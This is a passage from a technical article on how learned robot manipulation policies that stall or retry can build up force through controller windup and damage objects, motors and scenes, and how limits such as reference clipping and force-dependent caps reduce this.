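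The same three policies could also freeze instead of looping. In a task that required leaving a given number of objects in a bowl, they failed all 150 trials that used combinations of number and action missing from the training instructions. The robot did nothing in 148 of those trials. A 60-second cap ends frozen and looping trials alike, so a success rate alone can't distinguish them.

These studies also do not show how often loops occur per hour of ordinary work. The Siemens study comes closest to everyday use, but it covers a single work cell during about two weeks on site, with people clearing away each bag. A fleet of robots running unattended may have no experimenter to end the trial.

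## Why can force and speed build up when a robot is stuck?

A looping arm does less harm in free air, as the hovering SO-101 was, than when it is touching something. When the arm is pressed against an obstruction, the spring-like pull of its low-level controller can build up, and the stored energy turns into speed if the obstruction gives way.

### Force from a position error

An impedance controller computes its force from the formula for a spring and a damper:

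F = k·e + d·ė

The error e is the distance between the commanded position and the hand's real position, and ė is how fast that distance changes. The stiffness k is the spring's force per metre of error, and the damping d is the damper's force per unit of speed. When an arm stands still against an obstacle, the damper adds little, so the force is roughly the stiffness times the error. With a stiffness of 1000 N/m, a target 1 cm below a table top makes the hand press down with 10 N, about the weight of a litre of water.

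A policy that outputs positions can therefore press on a surface only by aiming past it. *The Shortcomings of Force-from-Motion in Robot Learning* (Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues, 2024) calls this force-from-motion. In its example, an arm that slides along a rail must push a cube. The cube moves only when the force exceeds friction, so the policy must set its target far enough beyond the cube. If the spring is soft or the cube is heavy, that target may lie past the end of the arm's range. A stiffer spring solves that problem but is a poor choice when people are nearby or the task requires the arm to yield.

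How far a policy aims past a surface depends on its demonstrations. In *IMPACT*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Diffusion Policy to pick up and place a 2.5 kg dumbbell. It succeeded in 18 of 25 trials with that dumbbell and in none of 25 with a 5 kg one. Their controller had a stiffness of 400 N/m, so the extra 2.5 kg, about 25 N, would pull the hand another 6 cm below its target. The demonstrations included no examples of aiming that much higher to compensate.

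Most learned policies still produce contact force in this indirect way, according to *Wrench-ACT* (2026). The paper's own policy instead sets the stiffness to zero and outputs forces and torques directly, so a growing position error doesn't add force, although the policy could still output too much force.

The formula puts no upper limit on force. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that a commanded pose can produce unbounded forces if it causes a collision. On a real robot, the motors' maximum torque or a software limit eventually stops the force from rising. Zhang and Deng's survey *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) points out that the low-level controller cannot distinguish intended contact from an obstacle, so it keeps pushing until something gives way or a limit stops it. The policy does not observe this conversion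 of position into force.

### Where the next step starts

Many policies output small movements, such as "4 mm down", instead of a fixed position. The software adds each movement to a starting position, and the choice of starting position largely determines whether force builds up.

Suppose a plug is caught on the rim of a socket, the stiffness is 1000 N/m, and the policy commands another 4 mm down every 0.1 seconds. If the software adds each step to the previous target, the target moves down at 4 cm per second while the plug stays where it is, and the force rises by 40 N every second. If the software instead adds each step to the hand's measured position, the target stays 4 mm below the stationary hand, and the force stays near 4 N.

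| Time stuck | Force, adding to the previous target | Energy stored in the spring | Force, adding to the measured position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 4 N | 0.008 J | 4 N |
| 0.5 s | 20 N | 0.2 J | 4 N |
| 1 s | 40 N | 0.8 J | 4 N |
| 2 s | 80 N | 3.2 J | 4 N |

(The energy column applies when the software adds to the previous target. The figures leave out the damper and assume that the plug and socket do not give.)

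Common robot-learning software offers both options. ManiSkill is a library of simulated robot tasks, and its *Controllers / Action Spaces* documentation describes one joint controller that sets the new target to the current position plus the action, and another that sets it to the last target plus the action. Controllers that steer the hand use the measured pose by default, according to ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.agents.controllers.pd_ee_pose*. robosuite, another simulation library, lets the user update the goal from either the "achieved" position or the "desired" one. Its documentation recommends the desired goal for following a sequence of targets without lagging or overshooting.

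The main reason to add each step to the previous target is accuracy. If friction holds the arm back, a 4 mm step from the measured position may produce too little force to move it, and the next step will be just as weak. *IndustReal* (2023), which used policies trained in simulation to assemble pegs, gears and plugs, tested both methods on a real Franka arm. Adding to the previous target, a change of one or two lines of code, brought the hand to within about 2 mm of its goal, while adding to the measured position left a substantially larger error.

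The same accumulation that overcomes friction also builds up force against a socket rim. *IndustReal* calls this windup, a term from classical control, and warns that the growing error can make the arm unstable during contact. It offers a variant with reference clipping, which keeps the target within a fixed distance of the hand.

Windup also delays the retreat. After two seconds on the rim, the target is 8 cm below the hand. If the policy reverses and commands 4 mm up every 0.1 seconds, the target takes another two seconds to rise back to the hand, and the plug keeps pressing on the rim until it does. In an inner loop, where nothing resets the target, a second try can begin with force left over from the first.

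Action chunks can make force build up even when the target does not keep moving away indefinitely. If the software computes every target in a chunk from the hand's position at the start of that chunk, the targets advance until the next prediction and then jump back. With ten 4 mm steps per chunk, the force in the example would climb to 40 N, drop to 4 N and climb again.

Other policies output absolute positions. ACT and π0, for example, predict joint angles, as Zhang and Deng note, so their errors do not add up from step to step, but the force can still be high. If the demonstrations ended with the plug 3 cm inside the socket, a policy that copies them will send a plug stuck on the rim towards a target 3 cm below it. At a stiffness of 1000 N/m, the force rises as the target descends and then stays at 30 N. This would fit the plateau in Parés-Morlans and colleagues' force recordings, although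 a force limit would produce the same shape.

### When the obstruction gives way

A stretched spring stores ½·k·e² of energy, so doubling the error quadruples the energy. If the plug slips off the rim after two seconds, the spring in the example releases 3.2 J, which is 400 times the energy stored with a 4 mm error.

The hand's speed then depends on its mass and on the damper. For an arm that behaves like a 3 kg mass, the spring alone would produce a top speed of about 1.5 m/s. With critical damping, which is just enough to keep the hand from swinging past its target, the peak would be about 0.5 m/s, still 13 times the speed the policy commanded. With the 4 mm error, the peak would be less than 3 cm/s.

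In *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance*, Cufino, Mariniello and colleagues (2026) warn that the target keeps drifting away when their robot's hand stalls, and that a distant target may cause a large acceleration when the resistance suddenly gives way. They therefore cap the position error at 5 cm. Their warning follows from the spring law, not from a recorded accident.

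If the software adds each step to the previous target, making a policy faster would strengthen both effects. The force grows at a rate equal to the stiffness times the commanded speed. If a developer runs the same motions at double speed, the plug in the example reaches 80 N after one second instead of two, so a person watching the robot or a program checking for a stall has half as long to react. This follows from the formula, but a robot with a low force limit would be much less affected.

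### Stiffening on purpose

Sometimes an arm is stuck only because it pushes too weakly. A camera image does not show how tightly a bottle is closed, and a soft controller may be unable to turn the cap even when the policy commands the right motion. Many adaptive controllers soften the arm when contact forces rise, which protects the parts but doesn't loosen a tight cap. Cufino and colleagues' method, adaptive stiffening, instead raises the stiffness when the arm meets resistance, and it runs underneath an unmodified policy.

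The method needs no force sensor because a supervising program detects stalls by comparing the speed the policy commands with the speed the hand reaches. If the hand moves at less than a quarter of the commanded speed for 0.4 seconds, the program treats it as stalled and starts to add stiffness. It adds stiffness only along the direction of the current action chunk, so the arm stays soft in every other direction. The stiffness takes at least 7.5 seconds to reach its maximum.

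Once the hand reaches half the commanded speed, the program stops adding stiffness but keeps what it has added, because removing it immediately could stall the arm again. It lets the stiffness decay once the policy has gone 1.2 seconds without commanding motion in that direction. The arm is therefore at its stiffest just as the cap comes loose. The program raises the damping along with the stiffness, which should soften the jerk when the cap releases.

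Cufino and colleagues tested this by having a Franka arm unscrew a bottle cap and push a small metal fastener along a groove until it met a row of others, which the arm then had to push too. Each task had six levels of resistance, and the demonstrations covered only the lower four. Across 60 trials, adaptive stiffening raised the success rate from 52% to 90%. At the two levels missing from the demonstrations, the ordinary controller failed all 20 trials, and the adaptive one succeeded in 16. An arm that was stiff in every direction could also do the hardest pushing task, but its sideways force typically peaked at 48 N, compared with 18 N for adaptive stiffening.

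Pushing harder is right for a tight cap because the resistance has a limit the arm can reach. Once the torque exceeds that limit, the cap starts to turn, and the program detects the motion and stops adding stiffness. A glued cap produces the same signal at first, because the policy commands motion and the hand doesn't move. But no force the robot can safely apply will produce the motion that ends the stiffening.

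The program has no rule for giving up when the arm stays stuck. If the policy stops commanding motion while the arm is still stuck, the added stiffness stops growing but remains until the arm makes progress. In the pushing task, the added stiffness can reach 2000 N/m. With the error capped at 5 cm, the added spring alone could push with up to 100 N on an object that will never move. The hardest level in the experiment needed about 63 N.

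Cufino and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit tasks where the arm should yield or might meet an unexpected obstacle. They suggest adding a higher-level program to decide which kind of task it is. Their experiment can't show how much harm a wrong decision would do, because none of the levels was impossible. Adaptive stiffening succeeded in at least three of five trials at every level.

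The stall detector may be useful even without the stiffening. Running in the background without adding force, it detected the stall in 28 of the ordinary controller's 29 failures. An engineer could use the same signal to stop the arm. The signal shows that the arm is stuck but not whether more force would free it.

### From one attempt to the next

Force builds up within one attempt, and resetting the target clears it. robosuite has a function that, by default, moves the goal to the arm's current position, which reduces the error to zero and relaxes the spring. Returning the arm to its home pose, as Telrandhe and Sharma did with the SO-101, normally has the same effect. If nothing else has changed, the arm then presses no harder on the tenth attempt than on the first.

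Escalation is a rise in force from one attempt to the next. It requires something that persists through the reset between attempts, such as a rule, a stored number or a change in the object itself. There is little measured evidence of escalation in learned policies. The clearest example is a hand-written controller designed to escalate.

In *SAFE*, Wang, Kamat and Bhansali (2026) built that controller for a gripper that has to pick up objects of unknown weight and fragility. The gripper closes gently and the arm tries to lift the object slightly. If acoustic sensors on a finger detect the vibrations of a slip, the arm returns to its starting height and the gripper closes again with 1.2 times the previous motor current. The cycle repeats until the object stays in the grip, the sensors detect a fracture or the current exceeds the motor's limit.

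A glass beaker coated with soap took 13 test lifts, and twelve increases of 20% multiply the current by almost nine. Escalation was useful because no single grip suited every object. A fixed current of 50 mA failed to hold a soap bottle in all eight trials, and 300 mA broke an eggshell in all ten. The adaptive controller succeeded in 42 of 46 trials. It also had two conditions that ended the escalation, which a program that only orders a harder grip after each failure might lack.

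A planner can escalate without any such rule. In *Unfettered Forceful Skill Acquisition with Physical Reasoning and Coordinate Frame Labeling* (Xie, Conway and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model chose the forces and torques for a robot arm. One task was to push a bottle across a table. The bottle, filled to 1 kg, was heavier than the model usually estimated, and the model's first choice of force was often too weak. The model then received data from the failed attempt and chose again. The success rate rose from 25% to 70% after one round of feedback and reached 100% after three.

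The model presumably increased the force each time, though the size of the increases can't be determined from a success rate. The heavy bottle needed more force, but if it had been stuck to the table, the same feedback could have led the model to keep raising the force.

Low-level controllers can also carry information from one attempt to the next. Gao and colleagues designed one that estimates the load on the hand and learns to supply a matching force in advance. After the robot had moved a 2.5 kg dumbbell and the researchers had reset the scene, the controller used what it had learned to compensate for the weight immediately on the next lift. If an object were bolted to the table, the controller might treat the resistance as weight and begin the next attempt with a stronger pull. Adaptive stiffening could have a similar effect, because its program keeps the added stiffness after an unresolved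 stall. Unless another program resets it, the next push would start with the stiffness that the last one reached. Neither team tested repeated failures, so both possibilities are inferences from how the controllers work.

The object can also retain the effects of earlier tries. *PACE* (2026), a paper on policies for inserting plugs and pegs, describes a failed USB insertion in which the policy corrected its position several times after hitting the socket. Each correction moved the gripper towards the right place. But the arm moved sideways while it was still lifting, and it did not lift far enough to break contact, so the tip stayed on the socket and acted as a pivot. The plug tilted further with each correction until it jammed. This happened within a single run, but a new attempt that began with the jammed plug would start with the plug already tilted.

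Jamming of this kind is common in assembly. In 120 real insertion attempts with *IndustReal*, the arm inserted the part at least partly 110 times and fully 100 times. Almost all of the incomplete insertions were due to parts wedging in their sockets or holes. Resetting the target relaxes the controller's spring but does not straighten a wedged part, so the next attempt may need more force than the first, even with the same policy and controller.

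## What do repeated attempts do to the object, the robot and the scene?

A failed attempt can do lasting harm, such as wedging a part, crushing or scratching an object, overheating and wearing the robot's motors, or pushing things out of reach. Most published measurements cover single attempts or short trials, so estimating the effect of a long loop takes some extrapolation.

### Crushed eggs and broken gears

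A fragile object can be held safely only within a narrow range of grip forces. In *VisForce*, Lee and Lim (2026) trained a robot hand to pick up an egg with a chosen force in each finger. They set the weak grip at 0.12 N so that the egg would slip, the suitable grip at 0.4 N, and the strong grip at 1.0 N so that the egg would break. A robot that started at 0.4 N and gripped 25% harder after every slip would exceed 1.0 N at the fifth increase.

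Lee and Lim counted a grasp as successful only if the hand lifted the object without dropping or damaging it. Their policy, which receives forces as arrows drawn on the camera image, succeeded with the egg in 70% of 20 trials and with a toothpaste tube in 80%. A version that received the same forces as numbers succeeded in 35% of trials with the egg and 5% with the tube. The failures include slips and breakages, so the better policy may have broken the egg in up to 30% of trials.

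Other policies also struggle to handle delicate objects without damaging them. *MIM-VLA* (2026) describes a policy that learned from gentle demonstrations and uses feedback from the gripper's motor. It grasped breakable objects from its training set without damage half the time, but it managed this with a raw egg, which it had not trained on, in only six of 20 trials. In *VISTA* (2026), a comparison policy either failed to lift a block of tofu or crushed it, and it creased playing cards.

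*ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) estimates damage in simulation for a larger set of objects. Ordinary robot simulators treat every object as rigid, so an egg can't break. Park and colleagues recorded where and how hard the gripper squeezed, then calculated the force at which a real object would crack or deform under that grip. They tested ten public policies on a simulated WidowX arm, and the results below are averages across all ten.

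| Object | Task completed | Task completed with the object intact |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 45.0% | 0.8% |
| Boiled potato | 60.0% | 0.8% |
| Strawberry | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| Paper cup | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Cherry tomato | 73.3% | 65.0% |
| Walnut | 56.7% | 56.7% |

The policies mostly commanded the gripper to open or close fully, whatever the object. Park and colleagues link this to the training data, which often label the gripper simply as open or closed. The first firm grasp would usually break an egg, so the number of attempts hardly matters. Repetition matters more for the cherry tomato, which survives most grasps but not all.

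These breakages are calculated, and nobody has yet checked them against real robots, although the eggshell model came within 8% to 21% of published breaking loads. The method also leaves out drops, impacts and the way a dented cup changes the next grasp, all of which would matter in a retry loop.

In industrial assembly, a plug that lands off-centre can bend a pin, which then blocks even a well-aimed second try. Repeated sliding across a socket rim scratches both surfaces. In *FORGE-plus*, Rah and Oh (2026) simulated a robot fitting a fragile plastic gear onto a shaft to study breakage during retries. The gear's breaking force varied around 38 N. When nothing went wrong, two different grippers fitted it 456 times without a breakage.

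Rah and Oh then made the gear slip in the gripper, which tilted it by 7 to 10 degrees, too far to fit the shaft. One recovery program pressed repeatedly, raising the permitted force by 25% each time. With a Franka gripper, it broke 24 of 25 gears and fitted one. With a Robotiq gripper, the tilted gear never took the load, so the program neither broke nor fitted any.

A gentler program chose among several recovery moves and never raised the force limit, but it still broke three of 25 gears with each gripper. On the Robotiq, peak force averaged 23.0 N in these trials, compared with 15.9 N when nothing went wrong. Retrying therefore applied more force than a clean first attempt even though the limit stayed the same, but the gear's tilt probably explains part of the difference. The policy was no safer on that gripper without a recovery program, as it kept lowering the tilted gear onto the shaft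 and broke five of 25.

### Hot motors and worn gears

A motor that pushes without moving turns nearly all its electrical power into heat. In Source Robotics' *Performance and tests*, a small gripper opened and closed empty every 2.5 seconds for a week, and its motor reached 42°C in a 33°C room. When the gripper held an object for 24 hours at a modest, constant current, the motor settled at 62°C. An arm that hovers and sweeps through free air should therefore heat its motors much less than one that keeps squeezing or pushing.

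A harder stall can overheat a motor until it shuts down. In *The Open Ant* (2026), researchers loaded a small legged robot so heavily that its joints could not move while the motors kept pushing. One knee motor reached its 72°C cutoff after about 30 minutes. A retry loop normally lets the motors rest between pushes, so they would take longer to reach that temperature.

Manufacturers build in protection against this. ROBOTIS's *YM070-210-A051-RH* page lists a maximum torque of 16.3 N·m and a continuous torque of 8.2 N·m for that motor, and running it near the maximum for too long triggers an overload error. The SO-101 uses the cheaper STS3215 servo, a motor with its own gears and position control. According to Feetech's *Product Specification* (2020), this servo enters overload protection after two seconds stuck at more than 80% of its stall load, and it cuts its torque above 70°C.

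The next position command clears the overload protection, which makes it less effective in a retry loop. Telrandhe and Sharma's policies sent about 17 commands a second. If the servo behaves as the datasheet describes, a policy that keeps commanding motion would clear the protection almost at once, and the motor could push for another two seconds. The temperature cutoff would still apply. LeRobot adds tighter settings for the SO-101's gripper, including a protection current of 50% and a torque of 25% once the gripper is overloaded, but lists no such settings for the five arm joints.

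*Nori A3* (Li, 2026), a paper about a household robot that Li's company sells, describes how servos of this family burn out. A program commands a position that the joint cannot reach, the servo's controller increases its effort over time, and the sustained current overheats the motor. On the SO-101, LeRobot switches off the part of the controller that builds up this effort, but a blocked joint would still draw a steady current.

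Motor heat can also make later attempts less likely to succeed. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), an SO-101 arm lifted a cube in all 20 trials while its motors were below 45°C. It succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with the shoulder motor above 50°C, and in 14 of 20 with both the shoulder and wrist motors above 50°C. The researchers heated the motors by running the arm under load, as a long retry loop also does. The samples are small, but the result suggests that failed attempts can heat the motors and so make further failures more likely.

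Gears wear even when the servo doesn't stall. Feetech's life test runs the servo through more than 100,000 swings of 60 degrees and back at a fifth of its stall torque, or at least 12 million degrees of travel. Without a retry limit, Telrandhe and Sharma's arm moved about 6,000 degrees per attempt across its six joints, or about 1,000 per joint. At that rate, an average joint would travel as far as the servo in the life test after about 12,000 attempts, which is roughly a week of nonstop retrying. Twenty extra attempts in free air therefore cause very little gear wear.

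Stalls may be much harder on gears. In the forum post *Feetech STS3215 Gears Stripped* (Pratkanis, 2026), a hobbyist reports that the gears of an SO-101 stripped during stalls above 15% of maximum torque, and that three servos burned out. Li, by contrast, attributes these servos' failures entirely to heat. One forum post can't settle why they fail, but it is a reason not to assume that a temperature cutoff protects the whole motor.

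Long unattended runs also expose weak points outside the motor, including cables, which wear as they bend with the joints. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes a robot that works a game joystick and uses metal ball bearings to reduce wear on its 3D-printed parts. If a servo did not reach its target quickly, the current could spike and leave the servo needing a manual reboot. Telrandhe and Sharma had to re-seat their arm's wrist link after the first two of five ten-minute sessions, though they do not say what loosened it.

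### Nudged, toppled and out of reach

A two-fingered gripper rarely touches both sides of an object at once. If the object is off-centre, the first finger to touch it pushes it until the second finger meets the object. This centres the object when the grasp is only slightly off, but when the grasp is further off, the finger pushes the object out of the gripper or lands on top of it.

An object's shape affects whether a push slides or topples it. In a slow push, an object of width b tips over if the finger touches it higher than b/(2μ), where μ is the friction coefficient between the object and the table. With a coefficient of 0.5, a bottle 6 cm wide topples when pushed more than 6 cm above the table. A cube with the same coefficient slides because its tipping height equals its full height. A toppled bottle may roll away, and a policy that has only seen upright bottles may not be able to pick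 it up.

Some displaced objects are easy to recover. *VISTA* tested this by knocking an object out of the gripper and back onto the table during the lift. Its policy grasped the object again in four of five trials, while the comparison policy never did.

In other cases the robot can't repair the scene. A state is irreversible if the robot cannot, with its own abilities, return to a state where the task is feasible. A broken egg is irreversible for any robot, but a cube beyond the SO-101's reach is irreversible only for that arm, since a person or a robot with a longer arm could move it back. An infeasible task is different because it may have been impossible before the first attempt.

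Whether a state is reversible depends on the actions available to the robot. In Rah and Oh's work, pressing or wiggling could not straighten a tilted gear, so the tilt was irreversible for a robot limited to those moves. A robot that could put the gear down and pick it up again reduced the tilt from 9.8 degrees to 0.2.

On the SO-101, many of the failures that moved the cube were quick. Of 19 failed attempts to put the cube in the tray, 11 ended sooner than a typical success. Telrandhe and Sharma explain that the gripper usually opened over the tray and the cube landed beside it. Such an attempt takes little time but changes where the next one starts, while a long hover takes a lot of time but leaves the starting point unchanged.

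Those failures did not seem to make the next attempt worse. When the arm tried again without a person resetting the cube, it succeeded in six of ten attempts, the same rate as across all attempts at that task. However, this comparison excludes the worst outcomes, because the scheduler called for help whenever the cube was out of reach.

### How a small risk adds up

If each attempt independently has a probability p of damaging something, the chance of at least one damaging attempt in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, that chance is about 33% after 20 attempts. On the SO-101, 20 full-length attempts take about 18 minutes, with 48 seconds for each attempt and 5 seconds for each return to the home pose.

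Wear can make each later attempt riskier. If the 2% risk grows by a tenth with every attempt, it reaches 12% by the twentieth, and the total risk over those twenty attempts is more than double what it would be at a constant 2%.

| Attempts | Time | Chance of damage at a constant 2% | Chance if the risk grows by a tenth each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 s | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 4.4 min | 10% | 12% |
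| 10 | 8.8 min | 18% | 28% |
| 20 | 17.7 min | 33% | 70% |

The 2% is an assumption, and the real figure will be far higher for an egg than for a foam block. As a rough comparison, Rah and Oh's gentler recovery program broke three gears in about 89 recovery attempts with the Robotiq gripper, or 3.4% per attempt, although those gears were fragile, tilted and simulated.

The total can also be much lower than in the table, because attempts are not always independent. If 2% of eggs have shells too thin for the robot's grip and the rest can withstand it indefinitely, the thin-shelled eggs break on the first squeeze. Another 19 identical squeezes add no risk for the others, so the chance of damage stays at 2%. Real loops probably fall in between, because the grip varies between attempts and small cracks or bruises can grow.

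A damage rate measured on first attempts is a poor guide to the damage a retry loop causes. To measure that, an experimenter would have to let the robot try repeatedly on the same object and record which attempt caused the damage.

### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate doesn't show damage or retry loops. In an ordinary simulator, an egg that cracks on the way to its container still counts as a success, and so does a plug that goes in on the fifth hard push. A failure in which the robot hovers harmlessly counts the same as one in which it breaks a gear. Other measures can separate these cases, but each misses something.

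| Harm | Useful measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged object | Items broken; successes with the object intact | Hidden cracks and bruises |
| Excessive pressing | Peak force and how long it lasts | Whether this object can withstand that force |
| Gear and cable wear | Total joint travel | A motor that stalls without moving |
| Overheating | Motor temperature and current | Stripped gears |
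| Disordered scene | Objects displaced, toppled or out of reach | Small shifts that spoil the next grasp |

Peak force alone doesn't distinguish a brief knock from a long squeeze. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) therefore also includes how fast the force rises and its impulse, which is force added up over time. Policies that reach the same goals can differ greatly in how much they stress objects. In *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Ikemura, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a policy penalised during training for stressing fragile objects such as tofu achieved its tasks with 36.5% less stress on the objects than a policy trained without the penalty.

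*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds up small harms over the course of simulated household tasks. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a "health" of 100. Whenever the load on a part exceeds a set threshold, the program subtracts health in proportion to the excess. Twenty squeezes slightly over the threshold would therefore lower an object's health even if none broke it, but squeezes below the threshold would have no effect on the total, however many there were.

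The total's accuracy depends on its thresholds, which people set by hand for each object. Park and colleagues object that such a threshold ignores where the gripper holds the object, which strongly affects how much force a plastic portion cup can take in their tests. Policies on one simulated robot kept the cup intact in 57% of successful trials, and policies on another in only 7%. Their method calculates a new threshold for every grasp but does not carry damage over from one grasp to the next, so neither approach fully describes an object that gets weaker with each attempt.

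## What do limits on force and speed prevent, and what do they miss?

A limit on force or speed makes each push less harmful, but it doesn't make the robot stop pushing. Some limits are built into the low-level controller and apply to whatever the policy outputs. Others are only tendencies the policy learns in training, which can fail in unfamiliar situations.

### Keeping the target close to the hand

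The simplest limit in the controller is reference clipping, which caps the position error. *IndustReal* offers it as a variant, and *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for robots trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The policy therefore makes many bad moves during training.

If the position error can never exceed a distance Δ, the force from the controller's spring and damper has a limit too:

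F ≤ k·Δ + 2d·Δ·f

The first term is the spring's largest force, the stiffness k times the largest allowed error Δ. The second term is the damper's largest force, where d is the damping and f is the number of control cycles per second. The error can change by at most 2Δ in one cycle, from Δ on one side to Δ on the other, so it can't change faster than 2Δ·f.

When the arm rests against an obstacle, the error stops changing and only the first term matters. With a stiffness of 1000 N/m and a Δ of 5 mm, the arm pushes with 1000 × 0.005 = 5 N, however far past the surface the policy aims. Without clipping, the force in the earlier example of a plug caught on a socket rim reached 80 N after two seconds. Clipping also reduces the energy stored in the spring from 3.2 J to about 0.01 J, so the plug would lurch forward much less when it slipped off the rim.

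The second term can be far larger. SERL's controller runs at 1,000 cycles per second. For an arm that behaves like a 3 kg mass with critical damping, d is about 110 N·s/m and the second term is about 1,100 N. The term would reach that value only if the target jumped from one side of the hand to the other within a millisecond, which is unlikely because SERL's controller smooths the target before clipping it. The formula therefore gives a good estimate of the force in steady pushing but a very loose one for sudden movements.

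The clipping happens in the fast controller because the policy chooses a target only ten times a second, and each choice lasts for 100 control cycles. A circuit board with fragile pins may need a Δ of only micrometres. If engineers clipped the policy's output to that size, the arm would cross the free space above the board in micrometre steps, and Luo and colleagues expect that training would become extremely slow or unstable. In the fast controller, the target can advance by up to Δ in every cycle, so even a Δ of 0.1 mm allows up to 1 cm of movement per policy output. Once the hand meets an obstacle and stops, the clipped target stops too.

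Luo and colleagues considered two alternatives, a softer spring and a force sensor. A softer spring would also reduce the force, but it would make the arm less accurate. A force sensor adds noise and needs calibration, and engineers would still have to decide how the arm should move once the force reached the threshold.

Luo and colleagues tested the clipping by commanding a Franka arm to keep moving into a hard surface. The clipping kept the target close to the hand, and it did not hinder a fast movement through free air. They call the clipping crucial for contact tasks, but their experiments compare learning methods and do not test the controller with and without clipping.

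A later system from the same laboratory, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), kept the clipping for contact tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard. For fast tasks, such as whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, it commanded forces directly, and a limit on the position error does not restrain those forces.

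Clipping also does not reduce the hand's momentum. If a 3 kg hand moving at 0.5 m/s stops within 10 milliseconds, the average impact force is 150 N, even if the controller commands only 5 N. A speed limit reduces this force.

A limit on the commanded speed can't replace clipping, though, because it only slows the build-up of force against an obstruction.

### Limits that tighten on contact

A tight clip weakens the arm everywhere, including in free air, where there is nothing to protect. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a limit that depends on the measured force. Its UR3e arm has a force sensor at the wrist and inserts industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. In free air, the controller may command up to 30 N along each axis. When the sensor measures contact, the limit shrinks, and the push settles at 5 N.

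This arrangement is a feedback loop in which a higher force lowers the limit, which reduces the force, which raises the limit again. If the limit reacts too sharply, the arm alternates between pushing hard and letting go. Stranghöner and colleagues show that the loop settles if, near the 5 N target, each extra newton of measured force lowers the limit by less than 1 N.

The force limit falls exponentially towards a minimum value. Without that minimum, given a 30 N ceiling and a 5 N target, each extra newton would lower the limit by about 1.8 N, and the loop would not settle. A minimum of about 3.2 N is just enough to make it settle. The proof assumes perfectly rigid contact and a force that follows the command after one time step, so the limit still needs testing on a real arm.

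In 20 tests, Stranghöner and colleagues commanded the arm to push with 20 N against a rigid stop. The force took 0.3 seconds on average to come within 1 N of the 5 N target and then stayed close to it. A very fragile part could still break in that time.

When people steered the arm to record demonstrations, every insertion succeeded with the tightening limit, in 4.5 seconds on average. With fixed clipping, 90% succeeded, in 5.2 seconds on average, and the rest timed out because the clipping made the arm too slow.

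The tightening limit applies to each axis separately, so 5 N along each of three axes would add up to a diagonal push of 8.7 N. This made little difference for the connectors, where most of the contact force was along one axis.

### Teaching a policy to press less

A policy can also learn to use less force, but training doesn't guarantee that it always will. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) gives the policy the permitted force as an input. In simulation, a Franka arm pushes a peg into a hole tilted by about 17 degrees. The permitted force along the peg varied between 6.5 and 9.0 N during training, and the policy lost reward when the force approached or exceeded the limit. An attempt counts as a success only if the peg goes in and the force never exceeds the limit.

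Across five training seeds, the policy succeeded in 85.8% of attempts, compared with 50.1% for a controller with a fixed gain (a setting similar to stiffness). Little of this improvement came from giving the policy the limit as an input. A policy trained the same way without that input succeeded in 82.4% of attempts, and the 3.4-point difference could easily be chance.

The input mattered most when the limit was tight. At 6.5 N, the policy with the input succeeded in 36.9% of attempts and the policy without it in 3.1%. At 5.5 N, below the training range, He and Deng found no successes, although most pegs still went in. The policy advanced more cautiously as the limit fell but still pushed harder than the limit allowed.

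In *PAC-ACT*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) took an ACT policy trained on 800 demonstrations and trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward that included a penalty for excessive force. In their Contour task, a simulated six-joint arm moves a thin probe along the inside edge of a rubber ring and must touch four regions. They set the safe limit at 60 N and tested each policy in 50 episodes of 300 steps, shifting the ring by up to 2 cm between episodes.

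| Policy | Median peak force | Highest force | Force readings above 60 N | Episodes that exceeded 60 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 105.4 N | 8,452.5 N | 4.6% | 20% |
| Diffusion Policy | 6.8 N | 3,144.6 N | 2.0% | 56% |
| π0.5 | 8.4 N | 7,349.0 N | 5.1% | 88% |
| ACT after further training | 20.7 N | 120.9 N | 0.1% | 6% |

The main result is that ACT's median peak force fell from 105.4 N to 20.7 N, but the medians conflict with the last column, which gives the share of episodes that exceeded 60 N. If the median peak was 105.4 N, at least half of ACT's episodes must have exceeded 60 N, but the column lists 20%. The medians for Diffusion Policy and π0.5 are far below 60 N, yet the column lists most of their episodes as exceeding it. The other three columns all suggest that the further training reduced high forces, so the direction of the result is more believable than its exact size.

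It is also unclear how much of the reduction came from the force penalty, because the reward also penalised jerky and slow movement, and the average episode became almost three times shorter. Pang and colleagues trained a version without the force penalty, but report its success rate and path, not its forces. They repeated the main training with three random seeds, and all three policies reached 100% success, but they don't report the forces for each seed.

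After training, the policy receives only camera images and joint angles, so it has no force reading that would reveal a jam. Its highest force was still twice the safe limit.

### Removing forceful demonstrations

Another approach is to remove rough behaviour from the training data. *DISCODEMO* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning in simulation to generate demonstrations, then trained π0.5 on them. The reward function penalised jamming a peg against a board and unwanted contact, such as an arm link touching the table.

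A filter then discarded every failed run and any successful run in which unwanted contact exceeded 50 N at any step or stayed above 20 N for 150 milliseconds. In the insertion tasks, it also discarded runs in which the peg pressed on the board with more than 15 N beyond a small allowance.

Park, Kim and colleagues tested the penalty and the filter separately on two tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and inserting a peg into a board. They measured unwanted contact as an impulse, in newton-seconds.

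| Penalty | Filter | Unwanted contact, banana | Unwanted contact, peg | Movement of the peg board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
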